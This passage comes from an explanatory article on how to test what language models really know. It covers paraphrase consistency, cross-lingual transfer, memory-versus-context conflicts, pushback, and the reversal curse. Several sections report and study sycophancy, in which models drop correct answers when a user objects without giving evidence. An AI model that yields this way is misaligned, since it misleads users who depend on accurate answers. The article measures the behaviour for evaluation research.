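Real pairs of models can differ like this too. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared Llama-3 8B with its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models' average scores over many wordings were within 0.1 points of each other. But the older model's chance of getting five wordings out of five right was 10.0 points higher, and its chance of getting at least one right was 9.3 points lower. Someone who asks only once has about the same chance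 of a right answer from either model. Someone who can rephrase a question and recognise a good answer might prefer the newer model, but the older one is better for someone who needs the right answer however the question is worded.

### How often the wording changes the result

In an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers*, the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording individual questions changes the answers of 13 models. Four were from OpenAI, the strongest being GPT-4.1, and nine were smaller models with public weights. The questions came from SimpleQA, from TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions) and from two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500.

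GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, guided by hints such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone. Faghih and colleagues threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both questions asked for exactly the same information and a separate model found that each question implied the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these filters on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs and 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. To remove the randomness of sampling, the researchers made each model output its most probable token at every step.

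GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote. Wording matters more than these two totals suggest. The mismatch rate was 13.9%. Of the answers that were right in the original wording, 11.3% stopped being right under the majority vote, and 7.2% of the rest became right. On 1,040 questions, the model lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46, so the total barely moved.

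Those 91 questions make up only 8.8% of the set, though. The rest of the 13.9% mismatch rate comes from the third label, "not attempted". On about 54 questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in the original wording and mostly declined to answer in the others, or the reverse. That matters to a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer, but it isn't a case of knowing a fact in one wording and not in another. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only 1.1% of the questions right, so nearly all its mismatches were between wrong answers and no answer.

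The labels can also hide inconsistency. If a model names five different wrong venues in response to five wordings of the same question, each answer is labeled "incorrect", so the model counts as perfectly stable.

The table gives the SimpleQA results for five of the models, in per cent. The column for changes between right and not right is calculated from the flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report.

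| Model | Original wording | Any wording | All wordings | Mismatch rate | Changes between right and not right | Originally right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 11.3 |

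The last column is the most useful for judging knowledge because it starts from the facts a benchmark would credit to the model. GPT-4.1-mini has half the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 but loses a larger share of its right answers. Even GPT-4.1 is right in every wording only about two thirds as often as it is in the original wording. It does better on TruthfulQA, where it answers 76.3% of questions correctly in the original wording and 58.5% in every wording.

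Mismatch rates, averaged over the four benchmarks, were lower for larger Qwen-3 models and for models with thinking turned on. Thinking helped less with plain factual recall, and on SimpleQA it raised the mismatch rate of Qwen-3 32B from 15.0% to 20.5%.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, covered more models but used only multiple-choice questions with four options. They gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, models changed their answer between wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, and only one scored higher. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so someone who only wants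 to know which model is best can probably still use one wording.

The same study also found the consistent-but-wrong pattern. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion weights, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller ones. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, about 24% on average, as you'd expect if they always picked the same option number. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording the options instead of the question can also change multiple-choice scores, even for open-weight models with 120 billion weights.

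There is less evidence about newer models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase questions, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept the question's meaning but led another model to answer wrongly. They then tested GPT-5 with these paraphrases on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Of the questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it got 8.3% wrong when given one paraphrase, and 17.6% wrong at least once when given five. For DeepSeek-V3, an older model, the figures were 46.3% and 60.8%.

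If GPT-5's failures had been spread evenly and independently, at least one of five paraphrases would have drawn a wrong answer on about 35% of the questions it first got right ($1-0.917^5$). The real figure is half that, so the failures must be concentrated on certain facts. The numbers may also be too high, because a generator rewarded for causing errors will tend to find paraphrases that subtly change the question, and Yu and colleagues relied on another language model to catch those.

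*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for these two recent models, though it used only 15 questions, all about bird flu. It compared 30 repeated runs of each prompt with five reformulations, some of which asked for a particular style of reasoning. The answers were very similar in meaning throughout. However, the study did not measure whether they were correct, and a sentence that names the wrong club can be very similar in meaning to one that names the right club.

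Phrasing had no overall effect on WikiProfile, the question set that Calderon and colleagues built. Individual answers could still have changed a lot, since GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA also barely moved.

### Separating wording from chance

All-wordings accuracy depends heavily on how many wordings the tester tries, so a score means little without that number. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any wording of a fact correctly, and its errors are independent. It gets five out of five right with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$, and twenty out of twenty with probability $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. Lunardi and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where each paraphrase they added left fewer questions with a single answer.

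One remedy is to fix a number $k$ in advance and calculate the chance that $k$ wordings, picked at random from those the tester tried, would all succeed. If the model got $c$ of $m$ wordings right, this is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

and the chance that at least one would succeed is $1-\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses these formulas with $k=5$, which puts questions with seven wordings and questions with ten on the same scale. A fact that a model gets right in seven wordings out of eight scores 0 under the strict rule, but $21/56\approx0.38$ with $k=5$.

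Any-wording accuracy has the opposite problem, because every extra wording is another chance to guess. A model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on one wording and about a 76% chance of being right on at least one of five. Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve. They argue that guessing isn't a serious worry when answers are free-form, since a model that knew only that the capital of France was a city would have thousands of cities to choose from.

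That's true of blind guesses, but models usually make educated ones. The model with the Florence shortcut is choosing from a handful of Italian cities. BERT-large's top two candidates for Conti's birthplace were almost tied, so a small change to the template could have put either first. If a model has narrowed a date to ten equally likely years, and each wording acts as an independent draw from them, it has a 57% chance of giving the right year for at least one of eight wordings.

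Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models write paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right. But GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong, so it was mainly answering more often, and less accurately when it did. GPT-4.1's gain of 2.4 points looks more like a real improvement, though it is small compared with the 11-point gap between its original score and its any-wording accuracy. Some of that gap may be knowledge that is hard to reach, but this experiment doesn't show that most of it is.

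To find out whether the wording itself makes a difference, a tester can ask the same wording several times and see how much the answers vary. Suppose the model's chance of being right is $p_1$ in one wording of a fact and $p_2$ in another. Two draws from the first wording differ in correctness with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$, and likewise for the second. One draw from each differs with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within wordings from the disagreement between them gives

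$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If the two wordings are equally good, the excess is zero no matter how noisy the model is. With $p_1=p_2=0.9$, for example, answers disagree 18% of the time both within and between wordings. A tester who only compared answers between wordings would wrongly attribute this disagreement to the phrasing.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports results for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question and five draws per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, draws from different wordings differed in correctness more often than draws from the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%, so more than half of the disagreement across wordings came from the change in wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the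 model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

Taking the top-scoring token every time doesn't remove all the noise either. Repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly deterministic. Between different wordings, correctness differed in up to 16.4% of cases. Some of the mismatches in the 13-model test are therefore probably noise, but there are too many for noise to explain most of them.

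### When two questions aren't quite the same

"Where did Oasis first perform?" and "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" are similar questions, but they can have different answers because a band might perform on local radio before it plays a gig. If a model answers them differently, it may be responding to this difference in meaning.

Bad paraphrases lower all-wordings accuracy the most, since a single one is enough to make the model fail a fact. If 3% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, about a fifth of the questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase ($1-0.97^8\approx0.22$). Bad paraphrases affect majority votes much less.

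Faghih and colleagues tested how much their filter mattered by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to agree that the GSM8K paraphrases were equivalent. Llama-3 8B's mismatch rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, which seems right for weak models. For the strongest ones, a good part of the apparent inconsistency may have come from paraphrases that weren't equivalent. Testers will need to check paraphrases more carefully as models improve.

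ParaRel also had faults. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) found that it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, though the test allowed only one right answer. For birthplaces, the possible answers included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model could give two compatible answers and look inconsistent. Some templates produced odd English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström, Saynova and colleagues removed the duplicates and tested LLaMA-65B, a much larger model than BERT. It was right on 75% of facts with the original template and on 43% with every template, so cleaning up the data and using a bigger model didn't close the gap. The odd templates stayed in the test and lowered consistency for every model. A person who knew where Redpath died would understand "died at Edinburgh", so failures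 on those templates are still some evidence against the model, though weaker than failures on natural questions.

It is harder for a model to give the same answer when the question uses a different name for its subject. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, kept the question and the right answer fixed and changed only the subject's name. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to *The New York Times*. Asked for David Guetta's occupation, the model Pythia-12B answered "DJ". Asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". The reverse also happened. The model got a footballer's sport wrong when given his full name, José García Castro, and right when given his nickname, Pepillo II.

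Across 13 models, small changes to the spelling of a name, such as leaving out the full stops in "J. M. Coetzee", reduced accuracy the least. Aliases and abbreviations reduced it much more, and initials were especially difficult. Accuracy with a given name was higher when that name appeared more often in the training text, and often also when the person appeared more often under any name. So the models don't seem to store a completely separate set of facts for each name, or to connect all the names to one set.

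A person can also know a fact about Eminem and fail a question that calls him Marshall Mathers. Gottlob Frege made the general point with the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. Someone can believe something about one without believing it about the other. Frege concluded that sentences differing only in which name they use can express different thoughts. Other philosophers reply that such sentences express the same proposition, which people can grasp in two ways. On either view, someone who fails a question about "Jack Back" may still know what David Guetta does.

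A name can also belong to more than one person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Obama", which might mean Barack or Michelle depending on the context. If a question uses a less familiar name and gives no context, the model may answer about a different person from the one intended.

Testers can deal with both problems by asking separately whether David Guetta and Jack Back are the same person, or by putting both names in the question. If the model doesn't know that they are the same, its answer about Jack Back isn't evidence of whether it knows Guetta's occupation. If it does know and still calls Jack Back an actor, it has failed to combine two facts, which is a failure of inference rather than a failure to handle rewording. Testers don't need to make this allowance for misspellings. Pythia-12B also got the occupation of the baseball player Stan Coveleski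 right, but called him an actor when the question spelled his name "Covaleski". Someone who knew who Coveleski was would probably have recognized the name despite the wrong letter.

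## Stability across languages, contexts and challenges

An answer is stable if the model keeps it when something other than the wording changes, such as the language of the question, the text around it, the answer format or the user's reaction. Some of these changes give a model a good reason to revise its answer. Argentina's men were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should change its answer when the prompt reports the result. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller use this example in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) to explain why models shouldn't always trust their memories. A paragraph about plant cells gives no reason to change an answer about football, so if adding one to the prompt changes the answer, that is evidence against the model knowing it.

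Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bad kind of revision from a good one in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. *Unsupported yielding* means giving up a right answer when the user objects without offering new information. In their example, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, the user asks if it is sure, and the model says he is a poet. *Rational updating* means correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. In their example of this, a model asked who composed "Violin Concerto No. 1" says Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Max Bruch after reading a note about Bruch's concerto. This example is less clear-cut, because many composers wrote a first violin concerto and the note also identifies which one the question was about.

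One way to measure stability is to take the facts a model got right and see how many it still gets right after some change $c$:

$$R_c=P(\text{right after }c\mid\text{right before})$$

Some answers change by chance, so this test needs a baseline, as the rewording test does. If $R_0$ is the share of right answers that stay right when the tester repeats the same question, and $R_c$ is the share that stay right after the change, the loss due to the change is $R_0-R_c$.

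### Asking again

The baseline $R_0$ matters most when a model is unsure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how models react to objections by comparing each conversation with a copy that left out the objection. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even in the copies. Lucky guesses also lower $R_0$, since a model that guessed right once will often guess wrong the next time.

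Changing the answer format is a slightly bigger step. When Zheng and colleagues gave models their own earlier answers as multiple-choice options, the models generally stuck with right answers more often than with wrong ones. We'd expect this if the right answers came from knowledge more often than the wrong ones did, though a list of options also makes a question easier.

### Asking in another language

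Someone who speaks English and French can read about Oasis only in English and still say in French where the band first played. Testing whether a model can do this requires facts that probably appeared in only one language in its training data. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, with human checkers correcting the translations. The method assumes that a topic with no Wikipedia article in a language is also rare elsewhere in that language.

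When GPT-4o got a fact right in the original language, it also got it right in another language 67.0% of the time. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 65.0% but varied widely by language pair, from 100% (German to Indonesian) to 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese). Qwen 2.5 models with more than 14 billion weights got more facts right than the smaller ones, but carried over only a slightly larger share of them to other languages.

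Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested newer models on the same questions. They measured how often a model answered correctly in both the original language and another one, so facts it didn't know in any language also lowered its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.3% and GPT-5 50.9%, compared with 41.6% for Gemini 2.0 Pro in the original study.

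These failures could mean that the model lacks the fact when working in the second language, or that it has the fact but can't retrieve it. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Without hints, it carried over 62.3% of the facts it knew. This rose to 70.0% when the prompt named the language the fact came from, and to 75.8% with the title of the original article. With the whole article it reached 96.0%, so the model could nearly always understand the question and write the answer. Naming the language may make guessing easier, but it doesn't supply the fact, so some of the extra correct answers were probably facts the model had but couldn't retrieve without the hint.

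Piratla and colleagues go further and claim that most of these errors are scatter around the right answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a page only on Hindi Wikipedia, was established. It gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers still cluster around 1992, whereas they should be widely spread if it knew nothing about the organisation outside Hindi. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question in each language and compared the averages. For about 90% of the questions, the averages in the two languages were as close as two correct answers would be.

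That rules out complete ignorance, but a model whose answers scatter around 1992 may know only that the organisation dates from about then. Averaging can also make the model look more accurate than any single answer it gave. The average year for Kreeda Bharti was 1991.7 at the default temperature, with a spread of about eight years, but at temperature zero its answer was always 1986. For free-form answers, the researchers measured closeness by similarity of meaning, so an answer with a wrong name can still count as close.

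Names seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy when questions are translated. When Piratla and colleagues left the names in a translated question in their original spelling, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five reasoning models and found that script matters more than language. After accounting for how well each model reads each language, they found that a model was 12 to 13 points more likely to be right if the question was in the same script as the fact's original language. Being in the same language or language family made no significant further difference.

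Bandarkar and colleagues then started the models' thinking with the original name. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose by only 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. It's not clear why this helped so much less than putting the original names in the question. Perhaps models that think first have often already worked out the original name.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the link between names directly in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and also asked them to translate the names of each fact's subject and object. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction between two languages, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. Gemma 12B could translate at least one name in over 99% of cases, but got only 64% of the facts right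 in both languages. So linking the names seems to be necessary but not sufficient for getting a fact right in both languages.

Unlike these studies, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the model had read, for 500 facts. The researchers continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the facts. They then tested whether the model could pick the right completion from five plausible ones. Of the facts it got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. A model with no Persian training got 27.5%, so only about 12 points came from transferring facts from English. When the researchers kept the sentences about those subjects, the figure was 59.7%. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text instead made almost no difference.

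Their models were tiny by current standards, with 572 million weights, and Persian and English have different scripts. Larger models may carry over more between languages. But the experiment shows that a model can answer in two languages because it learned the fact twice. If a model names the Boardwalk in French, it may have read about Oasis in French. This matters less for a famous band's first gig than for the facts in ECLeKTic, but it makes success in a second language weaker evidence of a single piece of knowledge.

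A model's failure to answer in a second language is also weak evidence that it doesn't know the fact, unless the tester has accounted for names that differ between the languages. One remedy is to include both names in the question, as with David Guetta and Jack Back.

### When the prompt says otherwise

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on conflicts between memory and context. They told the models a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. Across 218 countries and tens of thousands of false pairings, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time on average.

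Most of the models knew the capitals. Without the false statement in the prompt, models with at least 1.4 billion weights got 85% or more of them right. But when asked who wrote a book, the smaller models rarely gave the memorised answer because they had never learned it. Testers need to ask each question without the false statement to distinguish a model that follows the prompt from one that never learned the fact.

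After the false statement, Qwen3-14B's answer depended heavily on how the question was phrased. It gave the real capital 0% of the time when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". That 95-point gap in the full results is larger than the figure in the paper's abstract, which says that phrasing alone moved models' reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points.

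Qwen3-14B must have learned the capitals to name 95% of the real ones, so its different answers to the two phrasings don't show that it knows them in only one. A false statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where "London" is the right answer. "Of course" sounds more like someone stating a well-known truth. The model may be switching between reporting what the text says and reporting what is true.

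Some of the other results are harder to explain this way. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 percentage points in some other models, even though plant cells have no bearing on whether the question is about the text or the world. The smallest Pythia model they tested favoured the false capital almost as often when the prompt said it was *not* the capital as when the prompt said it was, which looks like copying a recent word rather than accepting a statement.

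All the models received raw text without the usual chat format, with at most ten tokens for a written answer and no room for reasoning before it. Models in ordinary use might behave differently. In either setting, a tester could remove the ambiguity by asking two questions after the false statement, one about what the passage says and one about what is true. Only a wrong answer to the second would count against the model's knowledge.

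### When the user disagrees

A user's objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, even without an argument, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose users dispute 30% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by six. A model that was 95% sure should still be 76% sure, so it should keep its answer. A model that was 60% sure should now be only 20% sure. Changing an answer after one objection can therefore be reasonable, but it suggests that the model didn't know the answer very well. If the same user repeats the objection, the repetition adds very little evidence.

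Many models back down far more often than this would justify. Ma and colleagues asked four small models questions from PopQA. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When a model was wrong, they showed it the opening of a relevant Wikipedia article, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own view. The table gives the results in per cent.

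| Model | Gave up a right answer after an objection | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user stated the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 54.5 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.2 | 61.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.1 | 59.2 | 46.1 |

A model that knows its right answers and responds to evidence about its wrong ones should have a low number in the first column and high numbers in the other two. Only Qwen3 8B comes close. For Llama-3.1 8B, an objection without evidence was nearly as effective as an encyclopedia article, though the two columns cover different facts.

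Rarely giving up right answers under pressure isn't enough, because a model may also hold on to wrong ones. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B to resist pressure, it gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on PopQA the same kind of training reduced yielding without making the model worse at using evidence.

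*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback made two small models switch to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had been right, and to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had been wrong. This is evidence against the idea that pushback makes models check their answers, although some imbalance is to be expected, since a model that abandons a wrong answer can easily choose another wrong one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the imbalance shrank as models grew, and disappeared by 7 to 8 billion weights. It also argues for counting models that switch to a wrong answer separately from those that drop the right one without choosing another, which is sensible because the latter haven't accepted anything false.

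Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including some of the most recent, on moral judgements and arithmetic rather than factual recall. On the moral questions, how readily a model gave way to a user with the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how readily it gave way to a user who only questioned its answer. GPT-5-mini moved by 38 points when the user stated an opinion and by 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. A model's retreat rate under one kind of challenge is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle another.

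Objections had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own earlier answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. This is roughly what we'd expect from the Bayesian calculation. But Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points when its earlier answers had all agreed, while Claude Opus 5 didn't move on either kind of question.

In arithmetic, models sometimes improved their answers by changing them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the sum, and when it did, it usually ended up with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without redoing the sum, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. We should expect fewer improvements for facts, because a model can't calculate where Oasis first played and can only try to recall it again or recall something related.

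### Deferring while still knowing

A model that gives in when a user challenges its answer may still know the answer, just as a shop assistant who stops arguing with a customer about the price of a coat hasn't forgotten the price. The model might agree with the user because training has made it agreeable, or because it takes the user to be playing a game.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, looked at what models say after giving in to a user who contradicts them. They used only facts that a model had got right in two different wordings, which removes most of the lucky guesses. A user then contradicted the model up to four times, the last time with an appeal to authority, and stopped if the model accepted a particular false answer. Llama 3.2 3B accepted it for 95.8% of the facts, and a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 for 92.5%. For Qwen 3.5, the rate fell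 with size, from 89.7% with 2 billion weights to 55.4% with 9 billion.

They then asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, the DeepSeek model returned to the right answer every time. Llama 3.2 3B did so only 8.0% of the time, but was right 89.0% of the time in a new conversation. The two models would have looked almost the same on a test of retreat alone.

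Asking again in a new conversation is the less informative test. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that was right twice before the argument will normally be right again when the argument is no longer in its context. This shows that the fact is still in the weights, but not whether the model was only deferring during the argument. The DeepSeek model's return to the right answer in the same conversation is much better evidence that it was deferring.

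Dutta and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. The question in the new conversation told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge, while the question in the old conversation was worded differently. They ran a smaller test with the same final question each time, which told the model to ignore any earlier claims. The conversation history still made a large difference for Llama 3.2 3B, which was right in 16 of 46 cases after the full argument and in 42 of 46 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models weren't statistically reliable.

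A model that doesn't return to the right answer may not believe the false one either. In an earlier run of this test, five models were asked a total of 126 questions after the full argument. They answered 68 correctly, repeated the false answer to 20, and hedged or declined to answer on most of the other 38. Six larger models had accepted 87 false answers in total. When asked again, they gave the right answer in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and in 75 in a new one.

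A better test of deference would keep the argument in the conversation but remove the reason to please the user. Suppose a user has got a model to agree that Oasis played its first gig in London. The user could then admit to having made that up, or ask the model to write an accurate encyclopedia entry that an editor will check. If the model names the Boardwalk again, it was probably deferring. If it puts London in the entry and names a London venue when asked where the band first played, the false claim has displaced the fact for the rest of that conversation, even though the model would name the Boardwalk in a new one.

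## Answering a fact in reverse

Reversing a question changes which entity it asks for, unlike translating it or arguing with the answer. If a training text says that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, a direct question asks who Tereshkova was, and a reversed question asks who the first woman in space was. A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduces this failure with the Tereshkova example, and researchers still call it by that name.

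A fact says that one entity, $a$, stands in a relation $R$ to another, $b$. The inverse relation, $R^{-1}$, holds from $b$ to $a$ in exactly the same cases:

$$a\,R\,b \iff b\,R^{-1}\,a$$

"Child of" is the inverse of "parent of", and "was taught by" is the inverse of "taught". A reversed question gives $b$ and asks which entity $b$ has the inverse relation to.

People often write the two directions of a fact as "A is B" and "B is A". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that swapping two names isn't always a valid inversion. If Alice is Bob's mother, it doesn't follow that Bob is Alice's mother. The swap works for symmetric relations, such as marriage.

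Even with the right inverse, knowing the fact is enough to answer the reversed question only if $b$ describes just one thing, like "the first woman to travel to space", rather than many, like "born in Florence".

### Invented celebrities and real ones

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training text, so they don't know whether the text states a fact in one direction or both. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of sentences about these people.

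Every sentence put the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, to show the model that facts can be stated in either order. The researchers included 30 paraphrases of each sentence, and tested each fact with ten wordings that the model hadn't seen.

When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

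A model that scores zero could still have partly learned a fact. For example, Gemini's wrong Hebrew answers about Kreeda Bharti clustered around the right year. So Berglund and colleagues checked whether the right name was at least more probable than a random name from the training set. They tested only the facts with the name first, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs of each. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 the right name was slightly less probable on average than the random one. Adding more facts and paraphrases didn't help, and neither did switching to a Llama model.

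A blind guess among 30 names would be right about 3% of the time, so the score of zero needs explaining. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description. The right names had appeared only at the start of a sentence.

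In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues used real people, asking GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

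These two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, so its score on the direct questions for those pairs is 100% by construction. The scoring was also lenient in one way, because the researchers asked each reversed question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success. They did this because the prompt asked for any child of the parent, so naming Tom Cruise's sister would also be correct. A model that named a sibling all ten times would still have been marked wrong, so the model may have known the fact in some of the cases counted as failures.

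GPT-4 may also have withheld answers, since OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text rarely put the parent first, but they couldn't check, so they treat this experiment as less conclusive than the one with invented celebrities.

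The gap is smaller for the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them in the direct order and 74% in reverse. A likely reason is that many of those facts appear in both orders in a recent model's training text.

### What training changes

Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first.

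Jeon and colleagues work this out for a model with a single layer. Let $Y_{t,s}$ be a weight for how strongly token $s$, if it appears in the text so far, favours $t$ as the next token. Training on the two-token text "A B" tries to reduce the loss $L=-\log p(B\mid A)$, whose derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}}=-(1-p(B\mid A)),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,A}}=p(C\mid A)\ \text{ for } C\neq B,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}}=0\ \text{ for every } C$$

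Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The link from A to B therefore gets stronger, the links from A to everything else get weaker, and the links that start from B don't change. If the weights start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1 as training continues, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size.

The proof explains why training on a sentence gives the model no direct push towards the reversed answer. But a real model has many layers, and a change that improves one prediction can affect others, so it took experiments to show that nothing else in a large model makes up for the missing push.

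The model does still contain the information it needs, in an awkward form. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{name}\mid\text{title})\;\propto\;P(\text{name})\,P(\text{title}\mid\text{name})$$

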